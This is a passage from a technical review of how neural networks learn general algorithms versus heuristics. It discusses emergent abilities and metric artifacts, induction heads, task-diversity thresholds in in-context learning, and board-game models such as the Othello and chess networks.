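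Much of the improvement may also come from fitting a smooth function more closely, rather than from learning discrete skills, much as a curve drawn with more short segments follows its target better. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* proposes a theory in which both kinds of learning can produce power laws. A dataset may consist mainly of one continuous structure, which calls for smooth fitting, or of many separate clusters, which act like quanta and whose sizes follow a power law.

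### When a quantum is an algorithm

Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an indivisible module that might retrieve a fact or implement an algorithm, so the quantization hypothesis doesn't require each quantum to be a heuristic. They give arithmetic, as in "2534 + 7261 =", as one example of what a language model has to learn. They also cite grokking as a precedent for their assumption that a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn a quantum.

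Each of the 500 parity skills is a tiny general algorithm, because a network has to ignore 97 of the 100 random bits and combine the other three correctly in all eight cases. The network as a whole accumulates these algorithms. Similarly, a language model could accumulate skills as it grows while a general algorithm replaces the heuristics within one skill, such as addition.

The original formula leaves out this kind of replacement. It counts the quanta a network has learned and assumes that each lowers the loss once. But a network with thirty addition rules could have the same loss on ordinary sums as one that carries digits, even though we might count thirty quanta in the first and one in the second.

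Long carries can help show whether a network learns carrying as a single quantum or as a separate rule for each length of carry. Each extra column a carry has to cross makes the case ten times rarer. If the network learns separate rules, the hypothesis predicts that each extra column will take about ten times as much data. If carrying is a single quantum, the network should start to get short and long carries right at about the same time.

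## Emergent abilities: new circuits or effects of measurement

Researchers call an ability emergent when it is near zero in smaller language models and rises sharply in larger ones. If models add correctly only above a certain size, for example, the larger ones may have acquired a new circuit, perhaps a general algorithm in place of heuristics. But a sharp rise can also come from the way researchers calculate the score.

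### Sharp jumps with size

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such abilities and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

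The size at which an ability appeared on a given task varied between models. Google's PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA, with 137 billion, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, were near chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data or differences in architecture might explain this.

They also measured the loss on six emergent tasks. The loss fell with size even among small models whose scores stayed near chance, so those models were improving in ways the scores didn't show. They thought this didn't explain why the scores jumped in larger models.

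### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), proposed that the scoring itself produces most of the jumps. Suppose an answer has $n$ tokens and a model gets each one right with probability $p$. If errors are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^n$$

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

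| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

When a model's per-token accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, it gets less than a fifth more tokens right but more than five times as many whole answers. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model that gets 0.1% of answers right will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions and seem to lack the ability completely.

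Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether emergent abilities are an effect of measurement, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they instead counted how many tokens had to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

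They then examined published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. On LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks, the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which depends on the probabilities the model gives to the options. They could also create jumps by changing the metric. An image network's accuracy on handwritten digits rose smoothly with size, but the curve became sharp when a success required several correct digits in a row.

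Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quoted Schaeffer as saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper is more cautious: it says that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and explicitly doesn't rule out real ones. Its critique doesn't make exact-match scoring wrong, since a sum with most of its digits right is of little use to someone who needs the correct answer. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out, the critique targets the claim that the jumps are unpredictable.

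The smooth GPT-3 curves are also weak evidence about the models' internal mechanisms. They connect only four models, and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the second largest. If a new circuit appeared abruptly between those two sizes, the curve would still show an ordinary slope.

### Induction heads

A better-understood case of an abrupt internal change comes from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a sequence it has already seen in the same text. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again. If we treat each word as one token, the circuit works in three steps:

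1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position. The position of "Dursley" therefore also contains the information that "Mrs" came before it.
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head, which is in a later layer, searches for positions that follow an earlier "Mrs". It finds "Dursley".
3. The induction head raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

The same steps work for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so the model doesn't need a stored table of which words tend to follow which.

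Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. To measure how much the models learned from context, they subtracted the loss on the 500th token of a text from the loss on the 50th. The difference stayed below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had reached about 0.4, where it remained. A difference of 0.4 means the right token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, which for large models was only 1–2% of training. The overall loss curve also had a visible bump during this period.

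All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump, because the measure is a difference between two losses. Experiments also provide evidence that the circuit causes the improvement. One-layer transformers can't form the circuit, which needs heads in two layers, and they never improved much. Changing the architecture so that a single head could use information about the previous token made one-layer models improve too, and deeper models improve earlier. In small models without feed-forward blocks, ablating the induction heads removed almost all learning from context.

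For large models, Olsson and colleagues' evidence is mainly that the two changes happened at about the same time, and they had only 15 checkpoints to compare. They acknowledge that a broader change, such as learning to combine layers, could have produced both induction heads and other mechanisms.

Induction heads show that a circuit can form abruptly during training, but they don't explain jumps in ability between model sizes. Models with two or more layers formed them during about the same period of training and ended with about the same improvement, whatever their size. If a model with 13 billion parameters can add and a smaller one can't, something else must explain the difference, perhaps how the larger model uses induction heads, or other circuits.

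### Useful features before the loss falls

Circuits may also form without immediately affecting the loss. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, including binary addition and breadth-first search, a method of exploring a set of connected points. On six tasks, the loss stayed flat or fell slowly as training computation increased, then dropped quickly. The networks went through their training data at most once, so this wasn't grokking.

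Naidu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the intermediate values that a standard algorithm would compute. In binary addition, they could read some of the carries before the loss dropped. They call such values quiet features.

Learning to compute the carry in binary addition might not lower a network's loss at first. Each bit of the sum is the parity of two input bits and the incoming carry, and, as in the parity tasks, knowing only some of these three bits helps little or not at all. A network can therefore represent the carry correctly and still predict the answer barely better than chance.

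To test whether the features mattered, the team removed each one from the activations and compared the effect with removing a random direction:

| Task | Feature removed | Loss before removal | Loss after removal | Loss after removing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition | Carry | Near 0 | 0.031 | Near 0 |
| 16-bit addition | Next bit of the first number | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
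| 32-bit addition | Next bit of the first number | Near 0 | 0.789 | 0.00004 |
| Breadth-first search | Points waiting to be explored | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |

Most of the features therefore affected the answers, although one in 16-bit addition didn't. But these networks had already learned the tasks, since their losses were low before removal. The ablations show that trained networks use this information, but they don't show that the early features were already part of a working circuit.

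Many quiet features also became harder to read after the loss had dropped. Naidu and colleagues didn't investigate why, but they suggest that networks trained with more computation may represent the same information differently. If so, the features that appear first may belong to a mechanism that the network later replaces.

### Breakthroughs hidden in an average

A smooth loss curve can also be the sum of many small jumps at different times, as it was for the 500 parity tasks. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for finding such jumps without knowing in advance which skills to look for.

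Each training step moves a network's weights in many directions at once. POLCA estimates how much the movement in each direction changed the loss on each example, then groups examples whose losses changed in similar ways along the same direction. This can separate two skills even when predicting a single token depends on both, a case that caused difficulty in Michaud and colleagues' work.

The team tested POLCA on a 9-million-parameter transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 output tokens and up to 50 directions. Grouping the tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the cases that needed a carry. Carries made up at most 51% of any group. With POLCA, the highest share was 97%.

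That comparison somewhat favors POLCA, because grouping the tokens separately for each direction gives more chances to find one group with many carries. But the second direction alone produced a group where 90% of the tokens needed a carry, so the result probably isn't just luck.

Kangaslahti and colleagues also report that 35.5% of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had leveled off. Ordinary loss curves gave no such groups. But they date a breakthrough to the point where a curve bends most sharply, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The 35.5% figure therefore shows that learning continued after the average leveled off, but it doesn't measure how abrupt that learning was. Some individual curves do change suddenly, including in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, where the groups matched grammatical patterns.

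These results support the idea that a smooth average can hide many separate changes. They don't identify the circuits behind those changes, and researchers have so far used the method only on small models.

### Thresholds that remain under smoother metrics

Some jumps remain even when researchers give partial credit. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic, questions about chemical elements, translation between French and English, and conversion of phonetic symbols as examples.

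*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. It scored checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval (a similar exam in Chinese) by accuracy, the probability of the right option, and the Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so with four options, a perfect answer scores 0 and equal probabilities score 0.75. All three measures began to improve markedly only when pretraining loss fell below a threshold. A continuous metric therefore doesn't always produce a smooth curve, although the Brier score did remove the jumps in the LaMDA result.

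A threshold like this suggests a real change in the model, but not necessarily a better way of working out answers. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, cite earlier evidence that MMLU scores jump when a model learns to answer in the multiple-choice format. To study this, they randomized the weights in the last attention layer and output layer of a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. They then trained it further on mixtures of MMLU questions and news, repeating the process 80 times for each mixture.

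When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and one at 25% or higher. Above 20%, all runs scored around 25% or better. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model can go from zero to that score just by learning to give a valid answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter version reached this level in every run with 10% MMLU data.

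The smaller model's runs at 10% also formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split. But most of the difference between the groups came from the answer format, so it is weak evidence about whether the model has a general method for any of the 57 subjects.

### Luck in single training runs

Large models are so expensive to train that researchers usually train only one at each size, so a jump in performance between two sizes may partly reflect luck. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on addition 200 times at each size, with a different random start each time. They trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The networks received hints about digit positions and wrote their answers starting from the last digit.

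At many network sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that handled them badly. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

Suppose a training run has a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success at four increasing network sizes. Someone who trains one network per size could see a jump at any of them, or see a larger network fail after a smaller one succeeded. The average over many runs at each size would rise steadily. Each success in this example is real, but the size at which success first appears depends partly on chance.

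Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which avoids an all-or-nothing cutoff, and still found two groups. One change with size did seem abrupt. In networks with eight attention heads per layer, successful runs first appeared at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A network may therefore need a minimum capacity to learn the procedure, but even with that capacity, training may not find it.

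The split between successful and unsuccessful networks suggests that they use different mechanisms, although Zhao and colleagues didn't examine the circuits. Success on numbers five digits longer than those in training is better evidence of a general algorithm than a high score on familiar lengths, but it doesn't show that the procedure works at every length.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about emergent abilities often run together three questions that need different evidence:

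| Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Does a score jump? | Several metrics, a large test and many training runs |
| Does a circuit form abruptly? | Ablation or patching at closely spaced checkpoints |
| Is the circuit general? | Inputs on which heuristics and the general algorithm give different answers |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that researchers check a claimed jump in ability with continuous scores, questions of similar difficulty, different prompts and prompts without examples. It also recommends looking for internal changes that come before the jump. These checks can show whether the jump is real and whether something inside the model changed, but a model that uses a heuristic could pass all of them.

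A score can jump even though the circuit behind it formed slowly. In modular addition, the angle circuit developed over thousands of epochs, but accuracy on unseen sums jumped only when training removed the memorized answers. Outputs can also change sharply for causes unrelated to reasoning. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Pythia models' responses to a prompt containing only a number changed abruptly between the numbers 2020 and 2021. The likely cause is that the models' tokenizer represents 2020 as one token and 2021 as two.

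Conversely, a new circuit may barely affect a score. For example, long carries are so rare in random sums that a network could suddenly learn to handle them with almost no change in its test accuracy.

A circuit that forms abruptly may also be general for one task and a heuristic for another. Induction heads can continue a repeated sequence of any tokens, but ordinary text does not always repeat earlier sequences. Olsson and colleagues tested their models on the opening of a Harry Potter book, where "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. While induction heads were forming, the loss on "Potter" rose because the models now predicted "Dursley" again.

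A grammar experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows most directly that larger networks can become more consistent without becoming more general. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training questions fitted both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a heuristic that moves the first one. The two rules differ on "My unicorn that doesn't sing does move", where the heuristic would move "doesn't" instead of "does". On test sentences like this, a network scores 100% if it always follows the correct rule and 0% if it always follows the heuristic.

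The team trained 80 networks at each size on data in which 90% of the statements favored the correct rule. Most three-layer networks scored around 70%, so they didn't apply either rule consistently. With six layers, most networks applied the correct rule to every sentence and scored 100%, but some applied the heuristic to every sentence and scored 0%.

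## Learning from examples in the prompt: variety of tasks favors a general method

The grammar experiment kept the training data fixed and varied the size of the network. Other researchers have varied the data to find out how many different tasks a network must be trained on before it learns a general method. They mostly study in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. The model may recognize a task from its training or infer a new one.

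### Looking up a function or estimating it

Suppose a prompt contains two input-output pairs from an unknown linear function, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model must predict the output for an input of 3. The outputs include random noise with a variance of 0.25. All of the model's training prompts came from two functions, with slopes of 0.5 and 3.

One method is to look up the training functions and weight each by how well it fits the pairs. A function with slope $w_i$ gets a weight proportional to

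$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i x_j)^2\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The squared errors add up to 11.25 for the slope of 0.5 and to 5 for the slope of 3. Nearly all the weight goes to the slope of 3, so the prediction is 9.

The other method ignores the training functions and estimates the slope from the pairs. Ridge regression, a form of line fitting that pulls the estimate slightly toward zero, gives

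$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sum_j x_j^2 + \sigma^2} = \frac{10}{5.25} \approx 1.9$$

and a prediction of 5.7. If the true slope is 2, the right answer is 6.

Each stored function works like a heuristic that is right for one task, while ridge regression is a general algorithm for linear functions. But looking up a stored function works better on the training functions, because it needs only enough examples in the prompt to tell them apart. A network that learns ridge regression therefore has a higher training loss than one that learns lookup, whereas in modular addition both the memorized answers and the angle circuit could fit the training examples.

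### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on this problem in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each function had eight inputs, and each prompt had up to 16 examples. Each network trained on a fixed set of functions, but every prompt had new inputs and new noise. The team compared each network's predictions with those of lookup and ridge regression.

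With up to about 64 training functions, the main network behaved like lookup and did poorly on new functions. With more functions, it moved toward ridge regression. Lookup also approaches ridge regression as the number of stored functions grows, because one of them is then usually close to the right one. But the network approached ridge regression with far fewer functions than lookup needs, so it wasn't just doing lookup with more stored functions.

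To find out whether there was a sharp boundary, Raventós and colleagues increased the amount of training data while keeping the number of functions fixed. Below a certain number of functions, extra data made the network more like lookup. Above it, extra data made the network more like ridge regression. This task-diversity threshold was between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ functions, or 16,384 and 32,768. It depended on the setup:

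| Change | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|
| Smaller network, with half the layers and half the width | Falls to between 2,048 and 4,096 functions |
| 16 or 32 inputs per function | Rises to roughly 33,000 or 66,000 functions |
| Stronger weight decay | Falls, but predictions get worse |
| More layers or greater width in the small network | Rises |
| Greater width in the main network | No clear change |

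The threshold grew roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, although the number of possible functions grows exponentially, so a network doesn't need to see a fixed share of all possible tasks. The results on network size give less support to the idea that larger networks replace heuristics with general algorithms, since added capacity either raised the threshold or left it unchanged.

### What kind of variety matters

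The number of training tasks doesn't show how different they are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes 480 transformers trained on sets of tasks that varied in size and spread. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow range could handle new tasks within that range but not outside it, and adding layers didn't change this limit.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that the number of tasks isn't what matters. They studied kernel machines, which combine a fixed set of features and so can't form new circuits. With little data, these models predicted from the average training function. With more data, they approximated ridge regression. Turnbull and Simon's theory predicts that with much more data, the models would switch to lookup.

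They explain the general method as an unfinished version of lookup. A rough form of ridge regression multiplies each example's output by its input, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the new input. The formula for lookup contains the same simple terms, plus more complicated ones that depend on finer details of the training functions. A model that learns simple terms first therefore learns the general method before it memorizes the training functions.

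If this is right, changing those details should change the outcome even when the number of functions stays the same. Turnbull and Simon tested this on 12-layer transformers with 256 training functions each. With ordinary random functions, the network approached the general method and then began to memorize. When they adjusted the functions to remove excess kurtosis, a measure of how far a distribution's tails differ from a bell curve's, the network stayed general throughout training. A partial adjustment delayed memorization.

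*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) offers another explanation. In this study, the rarer tasks shared a fixed part of the training data, so adding tasks left less data for each. The network changed how it inferred a task because there was less data per task, not because there were more tasks. That can't fully explain the result of Raventós and colleagues, whose networks above the threshold became more general when they got more data per function.

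### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, treat the choice as a trade between how well a method fits the training data and how complicated it is. They model a network's output as a weighted average of the two methods, where lookup has weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ and

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

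Here $N$ is the number of training steps and $\Delta L$ is how much lower lookup's training loss is than the general method's. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of lookup and the general method, estimated by compressing the code and data each requires. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to trained networks. Lookup dominates when $\eta$ is positive, and the general method when it is negative.

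Early in training $N$ is small, so the simpler general method has the advantage. As training continues and $N$ grows, lookup's better fit counts for more. Adding tasks helps the general method because lookup then has more to store, and because lookup's advantage in loss shrinks as the stored tasks cover the possible tasks more densely.

Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time at which lookup overtakes the general method:

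$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

For example, if $\alpha = 0.5$, the numerator is 50 and the denominator is 0.1, the switch comes after 250,000 steps. If doubling the number of tasks doubles the numerator and halves the denominator, the switch comes after 4 million steps, 16 times as many.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, a classification task, and a task in which the network estimates the contents of an urn from the balls drawn so far. In linear regression, it accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' outputs. Wider networks memorized more, which the formula captured as a smaller penalty for complexity. These results are strong evidence about how the networks behave, but they don't show that a network contains two separate mechanisms. Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge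 that the length of a compressed program is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a transformer to implement.

Their account is similar to the one based on circuit efficiency in modular addition, but it implies that enough training should eventually favor lookup over a general algorithm, because lookup always fits the training tasks at least slightly better. In the urn task, even networks trained on many tasks slowly moved toward lookup. Raventós and colleagues saw no such movement above the threshold when they trained their small network for 2 million steps. Both results could be right if the switch takes much longer than that.

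### A race between circuits

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, studied sequences of ten symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. A table of probabilities, called a Markov chain, determines which symbol is likely to follow which. A two-layer transformer trained on sequences from a fixed set of chains could use four algorithms:

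| Information taken from the prompt | Look up training chains | Estimate from the prompt alone |
|---|---|---|
| How often each symbol occurs | Unigram retrieval | Unigram inference |
| Which symbol follows which | Bigram retrieval | Bigram inference |

Bigram inference is the best method for new chains. Suppose the current symbol is A, and A has appeared eight times earlier in the prompt, followed by B six of those times. The method adds one to the count for each of the ten possible next symbols, so it gives B a probability of (6 + 1) / (8 + 10), or 39%.

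To measure which algorithm was winning, Park and colleagues looked for the weights $w_a$ that made a mixture of the four match the network most closely:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\left[p_{\text{model}} - \sum_a w_a p_a\right]^2, \qquad \sum_a w_a = 1,\; w_a \ge 0$$

The mixture matched the network almost perfectly. Weights calculated only on training chains also predicted how accuracy on new chains rose and fell during training. But the formula requires a trained network, so it can identify the method that currently dominates, but can't predict which one will dominate from the data alone.

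Bigram inference became dominant above about 64 chains, or about 1,024 in a network four times wider. Park and colleagues think the wider network learned the lookup algorithms faster, which left less opportunity for the general one. When chains had only two symbols, they were so easy to store that bigram inference almost never appeared, even with 2,048 of them.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined the circuits inside networks trained on the same kind of task. The general method used an induction head. Lookup used a different circuit that averaged information about neighboring symbols into a single vector identifying the chain. When they copied this vector from the network's run on one sequence into its run on another, the network's predictions for the second sequence followed the first sequence's chain.

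The networks Gibson and colleagues trained had a threshold at about 94 chains. Near it, 64 networks that differed only in their random starts either formed the induction head early or didn't form it within 50,000 steps. To test whether the outcome depended on which circuit developed first, they slowed learning of the general circuit, which roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorization, raised the threshold tenfold. So at this threshold, the network ends up with whichever circuit becomes useful first, even if the other would eventually predict better.

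Just above 94 chains, the general circuit dominated only temporarily. The time before the network began to memorize grew roughly as $(7000 - K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of chains, so it would be 25 times as long at 6,300 chains as at 3,500. Above about 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect the general circuit to last, because the network can't reliably store that many chains. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, since no finite training run can show that a network will never switch.

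### When the general method fades

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports such a reversal in a network trained on images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labeled images and a final image to label. Some of the eight showed the same character as the final one, so the network could copy their label. It could also memorize each character's label, because the label stayed the same throughout training.

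To see which method the network used, the team gave it prompts with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so it could not answer from memory. Accuracy on these prompts rose and then fell back during long training, while the training loss kept decreasing. An earlier study with the same setup had missed the decline because it stopped at 500,000 steps, whereas most of the new runs lasted up to 50 million.

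Singh and colleagues call this the opposite of grokking. As in grokking, a penalty on large weights favored the general method. A moderate penalty prevented the decline for as long as training ran, but those networks memorized little. More characters, or a moderately uneven distribution with many rare characters, delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Depth didn't consistently help, but wider networks lost the ability more slowly, unlike in the Markov-chain and urn experiments, where width favored lookup. The team suspects wider networks had room for both methods.

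*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examined why the general method appears at all if the network later abandons it. In a two-layer transformer, a hybrid method replaced the general one. The network remembered which label belonged to each character but used that memory only to choose among the labels in the prompt.

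The two methods shared most of the second layer. At checkpoints after the initial learning phase, replacing the second layer with the one from the end of training barely changed the network's behavior. The network switched methods because heads in the first layer stopped passing information from each image to the label after it. Parts that develop for the hybrid method also help the general one form. A network trained only on prompts that require the general method learned slowly, but it learned quickly when it started with the second layer from the end of the original training run.

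A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why the general method then fades:

$$(L_{\text{prompt}} + \mu)\,L_{\text{memory}} + \text{competition}$$

$L_{\text{prompt}}$ and $L_{\text{memory}}$ are the errors of the general and hybrid methods, and the last term penalizes using both. If $\mu$ is positive, learning the general method perfectly still leaves some loss, so training keeps improving the hybrid method until it replaces the general one. If $\mu$ is zero, either method can remove the loss, and the model ends up using the one it learns faster.

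In the experiment, the general method probably had a small disadvantage because it had to match two different drawings of the same character. When the team removed this disadvantage by putting an exact copy of the final image in the prompt, the general method persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one, even though the networks could still memorize the labels.

### Evidence from language models

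Nobody appears to have shown a task-diversity threshold in a language model trained on ordinary text. Raventós and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that it is unclear how to divide such text into tasks and count them, and Turnbull and Simon left natural language to future work in November 2026. A direct test would also require pretraining many models on datasets of the same size but with different varieties of tasks.

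The closest results from 2026 concern the order in which abilities appear and the methods that finished models use. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) followed checkpoints of the OLMo-2 language model. At the first checkpoint, the model could already copy a label that occurred more than once in the prompt. The last ability to appear was finding the label of the example in the same class as the question. The 7-billion-parameter version could do this with 67% accuracy by 630 billion training tokens and still favored the right label at 3.9 trillion. The 1-billion-parameter version never learned it. So this ability didn't disappear with long training, but the test used only thirty prompts of each kind and didn't vary the number of training tasks.

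Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave 17 language models prompts in which copying a nearby example and following a rule led to different answers. About a third of the models favored the copied answer, a few favored neither, and the rest favored the rule-based answer. Further training on synthetic documents that defined word endings and then asked about them shifted models toward the rule. Many finished models therefore still rely on a copying heuristic, and the content of the training data can reduce that reliance.

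*Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that when models were fine-tuned with examples in the prompt, in-context learning faded quickly if the examples were chosen at random. If the examples were all similar to the question, models tended to copy labels blindly. Mixing similar and contrasting examples reduced the copying.

Variety in artificial data can also produce learning that carries over to real text. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model trained only on synthetic sequences. Given a million bytes of text in one of six natural languages, it reduced its prediction loss from 8 bits per byte to between 0.9 and 2.4. But what it learned from a prompt could still be approximate. After 8,192 examples of choosing the larger of two three-digit numbers, it was right 97% of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68% when their ratio was 14 to 15.

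## Board games and puzzles: rule collections and learned planning

In a board game, people know the right general procedure, so researchers can check whether a network follows it. A short program can determine which moves are legal in Othello, and strong chess programs search through future moves. Networks trained on games differ in how closely they match these procedures.

### Othello: a board computed from local rules

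In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on an eight-by-eight board. Each new tile must trap a horizontal, vertical, or diagonal line of the opponent's tiles between itself and another of the player's tiles, and the trapped tiles then change color. A program can track the board by applying this rule after every move.

Researchers trained a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters to predict the next move from lists of random legal moves, such as "C3, C4, D5". The network never received a picture of the board, but researchers could use linear probes on its activations to determine whether each square was empty and, if not, which player's tile it held. When they edited the activations to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board.

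In 2024, another team studied how the network works out the board and found a rule for squares in the fourth row. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron in the second layer shifts B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs" on the internal board. Another neuron blocks the first one if B4 is empty. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is also a heuristic, because it checks whether the squares are occupied but not by whom. It sometimes mislabels them, and later layers have to correct the mistake.

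The network seems to find legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of tiles that can make a move legal, and the team found neurons in three of the later layers that detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Ablating such neurons usually made the corresponding move slightly less likely and barely affected the others. The team's best guess was that the network uses a collection of independent heuristics, but they couldn't rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm.

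Commenters questioned whether a transformer of this size could do much better. The obvious algorithm updates the board up to 60 times in sequence, but the network has only eight layers. When it processes move 30, it can't start from the finished board after move 29, because it finishes computing that board only in its later layers. Another commenter argued that many local checks running in parallel could still amount to an algorithm if a short description could generate all of them. The A4 rule doesn't carry over to other squares, which is evidence against this, but that is only one rule.

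### What a network assumes about new tasks

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, introduced the inductive-bias probe to test whether a network also relies on the board when it learns something new. For Othello, it works as follows:

1. Give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on a small set of move lists, each with the label of the board it leads to.
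3. Let the network label other move lists, then repeat the process with new random labels.

Different move lists can lead to the same board. A network that relies on the board should give such lists the same label, and it shouldn't consistently give the same label to lists that lead to different boards. Vafa and colleagues score these two properties separately, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

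Pretraining on Othello didn't improve the transformer's score for treating identical boards alike, which was 0.70 with pretraining and 0.71 without. Its score for telling different boards apart fell from 0.84 to 0.62. With pretraining, four other kinds of network improved on the first score but also got worse on the second.

The networks tended to err by treating different boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reproduce the whole board, its reconstruction often had some wrong tiles but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. Pretraining had required only enough information about the board to predict moves.

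They also trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force depend only on $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law every time.

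Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it uses separate heuristics for different tasks. Their result is strong evidence that it didn't apply Newton's law to the new task, but weaker evidence that it predicts orbits with heuristics. The simulated planets didn't affect one another, so a geometric description like Kepler's ellipses would be enough to predict their paths. A planet's mass also barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the positions contain little information about that mass, which Newton's law requires. A network can therefore have a general method for its training task that helps little with a related one.

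### Chess: look-ahead inside a single pass

Choosing a good chess move often requires looking several moves ahead. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, does this with a hand-written search guided by a neural network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats each square like a token and chooses a move in one pass. It was trained to match the moves favored by earlier searches, a task that learning look-ahead would help with.

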